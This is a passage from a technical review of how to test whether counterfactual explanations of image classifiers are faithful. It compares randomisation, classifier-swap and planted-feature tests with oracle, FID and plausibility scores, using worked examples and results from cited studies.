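where c is a small constant. If both heatmaps are random noise, the expected covariance is zero and this factor shrinks to about $c/(\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c)$, which is close to zero. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks statistically resemble noise, which helps explain why they do so well.

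The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, so f becomes g(φ(x)) with a random g and an unchanged φ. The randomised network still cannot respond to a feature that φ does not respond to. In the two-feature example, suppose the lower layers pass on only brightness. The network can then use only brightness both before and after its top layers are randomised, so a faithful explanation should highlight brightness both times, and the test would count that as a failure. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of ResNet-34, whose shortcuts carry signals around each layer, and found that its outputs still correlated with the original ones.

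Guided backpropagation still fails the test despite these objections, because its heatmaps persisted even when every layer was randomised. But the objections do make intermediate scores hard to interpret. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer and reported the rank correlation between explanations before and after. The correlation was 0.26 for CFX (apparently a counterfactual method), 0.30 for gradients and 0.49 for leaving out one feature at a time. CFX's lower correlation could mean that it depends more on f, or just that it is noisier.

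### A random network among seven classifiers

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) generated counterfactuals for six trained image classifiers and for an AlexNet with random weights. They used the same diffusion model and the same 300 source photographs for all seven. In the standard set-up, they steered the edits with both f and DVCE's robust helper classifier.

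The table covers pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard. Five of the trained classifiers served as oracles for one another's counterfactuals, and the third column gives the range of their results. LPIPS measures how different a counterfactual looks from the original image. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the counterfactuals as a group differ from real images. Lower is better for both.

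| Classifier f | f gives target label | Oracles give target label | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 | 3.16 |
| Random AlexNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 | 1.18 |

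The random network never gave the target label, as expected. Yet the oracles placed nearly a fifth of its images in the target class, although the network had learned nothing about leopards. Väth and colleagues attribute this to the robust helper. When they removed it, the oracles placed between 0% and 4% of the random network's images in that class.

They recommend rejecting every image that f does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all the random network's images, but it would not remove the helper's influence on a trained f. Without the helper, AlexNet still gave the target label to 98% of its counterfactuals, but the share that the oracles gave that label fell from 32–43% to 3–10%. So most of what made AlexNet's counterfactuals look like the target class depended on the helper. That content may still be faithful, because the helper may have made visible a feature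 that AlexNet uses. Testing AlexNet on hybrids of the original and the counterfactual could show whether it responds to that content.

The oracles assigned the target class to about 70% of the robust classifier's counterfactuals, a far higher share than for the other classifiers. Yet the robust classifier was the least accurate of the trained classifiers with a reported accuracy, at 57.9% against 87.8% for ConvNeXt, so a high oracle score does not mean that f is right more often. The score also depends on the choice of target, and the robust classifier's average fell to about 48% with less similar target classes.

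Väth and colleagues attribute the other classifiers' low scores to the classifiers rather than the explanation method. In their view, most of these classifiers rely on features that do not really determine the class, so users should trust them less. But a flip that the oracles reject may also come from a quirk of f in a small region around one image, and the score cannot distinguish the two causes.

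The last two columns show that a method can score well on closeness (LPIPS) and realism (FID) while explaining a network that has learned nothing. The random network has the best LPIPS of all seven, and its FID is better than the robust classifier's.

### Swapping classifiers of equal accuracy

A swap test changes only which features f uses and keeps its accuracy the same, whereas a random network differs from f in every respect.

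In the two-feature example, one can build four classifiers by adding mixed images to the training data and choosing their labels. Labelling the mixed images by shape produces a shape-only classifier, and labelling them by brightness a brightness-only one. If all mixed images are labelled minus, the classifier needs both features for a plus, and if all are labelled plus, either feature is enough. Tests on further mixed images confirm that the training worked. All four classifiers remain 100% accurate on the original data, and the generator learns only from that data. One then explains the same images for each classifier and records which features change.

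A generator fails the test if it learns about f only from how f classifies the original images, because all four classifiers classify those images the same way. A method that queries f on hybrid images can pass.

The test needs more care when the features don't always match the class. Suppose shape and brightness each match the class in 90% of images, independently of each other within a class. The shape-only and brightness-only classifiers are then both 90% accurate. The table shows how often each feature changes in counterfactuals of an image with minus shape and minus brightness.

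| Method | Shape-only f: shape | Shape-only f: brightness | Brightness-only f: shape | Brightness-only f: brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained on true labels, all results | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Generator trained on true labels, valid results only | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Generator trained on f's predictions | 100% | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Faithful method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

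The generator trained on true labels does not use f, so its full results are the same for both classifiers. Once the user discards the images that do not flip f, the results differ and the method seems to pass. The test therefore has to include failed attempts. The generator trained on predictions passes legitimately, since f influences it, but 82% of its counterfactuals include a change that has no effect on f's output. (Among images with plus brightness, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% have a plus shape.) Checking only whether the explanations differ would miss these unnecessary changes, so the test should also count them.

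Early swap tests on faces had a looser design. *xGEMs* (2018) compared two classifiers that distinguish black hair from blond. One was trained on all such faces, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. A separate gender classifier then checked whether the counterfactuals had also changed the person's apparent gender. The biased classifier's counterfactuals did so far more often than the other's, and about ten times as often for blond women. They also changed the background more than the hair.

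*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) did the same with smiles, using one classifier trained on data that linked smiling to gender and another trained on data without that link. A good method should change gender often when explaining the biased classifier and rarely when explaining the unbiased one. The tested method, DiVE, revealed the bias better than an earlier method, although DiVE's generator had not learned from the biased data.

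Both studies show that counterfactuals can respond to f, but they do not isolate the effect of which features f uses. Biased training usually also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary faces, so f's errors change along with its features. The gender classifier also detects only one kind of extra change.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) comes closer to comparing models of equal accuracy, but it studies feature attributions rather than counterfactuals. Across 24 datasets, models with the same predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions, which Thackshanaramana calls an "Explanation Lottery". Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often differed between a tree-based and a linear model trained on the same data. By the standard of a swap test, however, attributions should differ if the two models use different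 features. Without knowing which features each model uses, we can't tell whether the attributions were arbitrary or correct.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run an equal-accuracy swap or either of Adebayo and colleagues' tests on counterfactual images. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists the label test only for feature attributions.

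### Planting a feature

A planted-feature test uses data in which the researcher controls what predicts the label. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) uses FakeMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with random new labels, each encoded in a strip of ten pixels in the top left corner. The digit itself doesn't predict the label, so a classifier that does well on new images must use the strip. A counterfactual should therefore change the strip and leave the digit alone.

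The FakeMNIST test exposes methods that alter images at random or miss a small feature. It is easier to pass than it looks because the digit carries no information about the label, so a generator does not need to change it. Like QuAC's synthetic cells, FakeMNIST lacks a redundant feature that the classifier could ignore.

Another test adds a shortcut to the data, a feature that is correlated with the label. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) made three versions of a dataset for detecting blond hair, linking blond hair to a copyright tag, a shift in intensity or a shift in colour. Planting a shortcut does not guarantee that f uses it, so the classifier's errors need to be checked for signs of use. The stronger the link between the shortcut and blond hair, the worse the classifier did on images where that link was absent. Most errors were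 on blond people without the shortcut or other people with it, which is good evidence that the classifier used the shortcut.

Before f was corrected, the counterfactuals changed the planted feature. After correction, the counterfactual for the same face changed the hair colour instead. This resembles a swap test, since the explanation changes as f shifts from one feature to the other. However, the two versions of f differ in accuracy, and a counterfactual that changes hair colour in the corrected version does not show that the planted feature has lost all its influence.

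Bender and colleagues also planted shortcuts in their 2025 tests of SCE. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with a method called DiDAE and six datasets, two of them synthetic. DiDAE uses a dictionary of directions in a large network's internal representation, each meant to stand for one visual concept. It shifts an image's representation along one direction, turns the result back into an image and queries f. A flip counts only if f changes its answer and the intended concept has changed.

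One of their examples has a natural shortcut instead of a planted one. The classifier distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, and the dictionary has 6,144 directions. The concept most active in the photographs was "trains", which doesn't explain the decision. Ranking the directions by verified flips placed rail tracks and graffiti just behind a direction that changes the car body. Earlier research had already reported graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, so finding it again is a modest check on the method. The tracks were a new finding, and correcting f along that direction raised its average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which supports the claim that f had relied on them. But no one knows all the features this classifier uses, so the example can't show whether the ranking missed any.

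Planted features also reveal when a method tracks the data rather than the model. Fathi (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, added synthetic artefacts to chest X-rays and used a separate artefact detector to steer the counterfactuals, which changed the signs of fluid around the lungs but preserved the artefact. Training with these images substantially improved classifiers on underrepresented groups. But if a classifier relies on the artefact, these counterfactuals don't show that reliance, which is what an auditor most needs to see.

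Testing whether a method misses redundant features requires planting two features and training f to accept either. A complete explanation of a minus image should then include both one-feature counterfactuals. The four classifiers built for the swap test can be reused here. Because their training included mixed images, they respond to such images more cleanly than an ordinary classifier would, so a method that passes may still miss redundant features in ordinary classifiers.

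### Scores that measure agreement with the data

Most evaluations score the finished counterfactuals instead of using these tests. Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the *oracle score*, the share of counterfactuals to which f and a second classifier, the oracle, give the same label. They had noticed that other scores reward tiny adversarial changes, and assumed such changes would fool f but not another network. They warn that the score may reveal more about the oracle than about f, and that an adversarial change may fool both. Väth and colleagues prefer to count how often the oracle gives the target label, because two classifiers can also agree on a wrong one.

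In the original 90% example, where shape always matches the class and f uses only brightness, the faithful counterfactual of a minus image changes only its brightness. A perfect oracle still labels the result minus, so the faithful method scores 0%. A method that also changes the shape, which f ignores, scores 100%.

Using more oracles does not solve this. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) re-scored its images with six other evaluators of varying quality and found nearly the same ranking of methods each time (average rank correlation 0.95). This suggests that the ranking does not depend on the quirks of a single oracle. But all the evaluators were trained on X-ray data and none was trained to match a particular f, so their rankings can agree and still favor counterfactuals that correct f's mistakes.

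An oracle is more useful for faithfulness if it judges something other than the target class, as the gender classifier did in the swap tests. Hvilshøj and colleagues generalise this idea in the *Label Variation Score*, which trains a separate oracle $o_l$ for every labelled attribute l. It measures how far each oracle's prediction moves between the original x and its counterfactual x′:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big(o_l(x)\,\Vert\,o_l(x')\big)$$

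X is the set of test images, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. If a counterfactual adds make-up to a face, the score for smiling should stay low, while the score for lipstick may rise. The scores measure what changed without requiring the true class to change. They don't show whether f responds to each change, and they miss unlabelled attributes.

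*Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) proposes *classifier discrepancy*, which tests how well counterfactuals work as training data. A second classifier learns to distinguish real images of one class from counterfactuals that change those images to the other class. The score is the accuracy of f, the classifier being explained, on real test images minus the second classifier's accuracy on the same images, so lower is better. For smiles, the best version of the paper's method scored 0.08 and the weakest 0.31.

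In the 90% example, the second classifier learns brightness from the faithful counterfactuals and reaches 90% accuracy, the same as f, so the discrepancy is 0. It can learn shape from counterfactuals that change both features and reach 100%, which gives a discrepancy of −0.10. The unfaithful method gets the lower score because the second classifier can learn a more accurate rule than f's from its images.

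Realism measures have the same bias. FID describes each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features in a neural network, and computes

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

If the features are shape and brightness themselves, each coded as 1 for plus and −1 for minus, real plus images have a mean of (1, 0.8) and a variance of 0.36 in brightness. The faithful counterfactuals all lie at (−1, 1), which gives them a distance of 4.4 from the real plus images. The counterfactuals that change both features lie at (1, 1), and their distance is 0.4.

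| Score in the 90% example | Brightness changed (faithful) | Both features changed |
|---|---|---|
| f gives the target label | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect oracle gives the target label | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier discrepancy | 0 | −0.10 |
| Fréchet distance from real plus images | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |

Closeness is the only measure on which the faithful counterfactual scores better, but adversarial noise also scores well on it. Hvilshøj and colleagues add that FID does not account for which original each counterfactual came from, so a generator could score well by returning realistic images of the target class regardless of the input.

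### Plausibility measures disagree with each other

Even as measures of plausibility, these scores are unreliable. In 2026, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, applied five counterfactual methods to handwritten digits and small photographs, with nine networks and every possible target class. They compared three measures of plausibility:

- *IM1* divides the error of an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images) trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower is better.
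- A version of Altmeyer and colleagues' implausibility measure uses the average structural similarity to real images of the target class. In this version, higher is better.
- *Moran's I*, a statistic from geography, measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. It is near 0 for random noise and near 1 for smooth regions, and Kareem and colleagues treat higher values as better.

The measures hardly agreed. The rank correlation between IM1 and structural similarity was 0.01 on the digits and −0.07 on the photographs. Full agreement would give −1, because the two scales run in opposite directions. The rank correlation between Moran's I and structural similarity was 0.26 on the digits and 0.17 on the photographs, where full agreement would give 1. On the digits, one of the five methods ranked first on IM1 and last on the other two measures. Papers that each report only one measure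 can therefore disagree about which method is the most plausible.

Even with better agreement, these three measures would not test faithfulness, because they compare images with other images or with themselves and never query the classifier f. Kareem and colleagues suggest that reliable judgements of plausibility may require people. But Dembinsky and colleagues note that if a counterfactual looks wrong, even a person can't confidently tell whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault.

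### Which test detects which failure

The table lists what each test can detect when the researcher counts failed attempts as well as valid counterfactuals.

| Test | Method ignores f | Method shows unused features | Method misses redundant features that f uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | yes | no | no |
| Shuffled labels | yes | no | no |
| Swap of equally accurate classifiers | yes | yes, if one counts the unnecessary changes | only if one of the classifiers accepts either feature |
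| One planted feature, no redundant one | only if the method misses the feature | no | no |
| Planted redundant features, known use | yes, if f ignores one of them | yes, if f ignores one of them | yes, if f accepts either |
| Oracle for the target class | no | no, and may reward them | no |
| Oracles for other attributes | only with a second classifier to compare | only if f's use of the attribute is known | only if f's use of the attribute is known |
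| Classifier discrepancy | no | no, and may reward them | no |
| Realism and plausibility measures | no | no, and may reward them | no |
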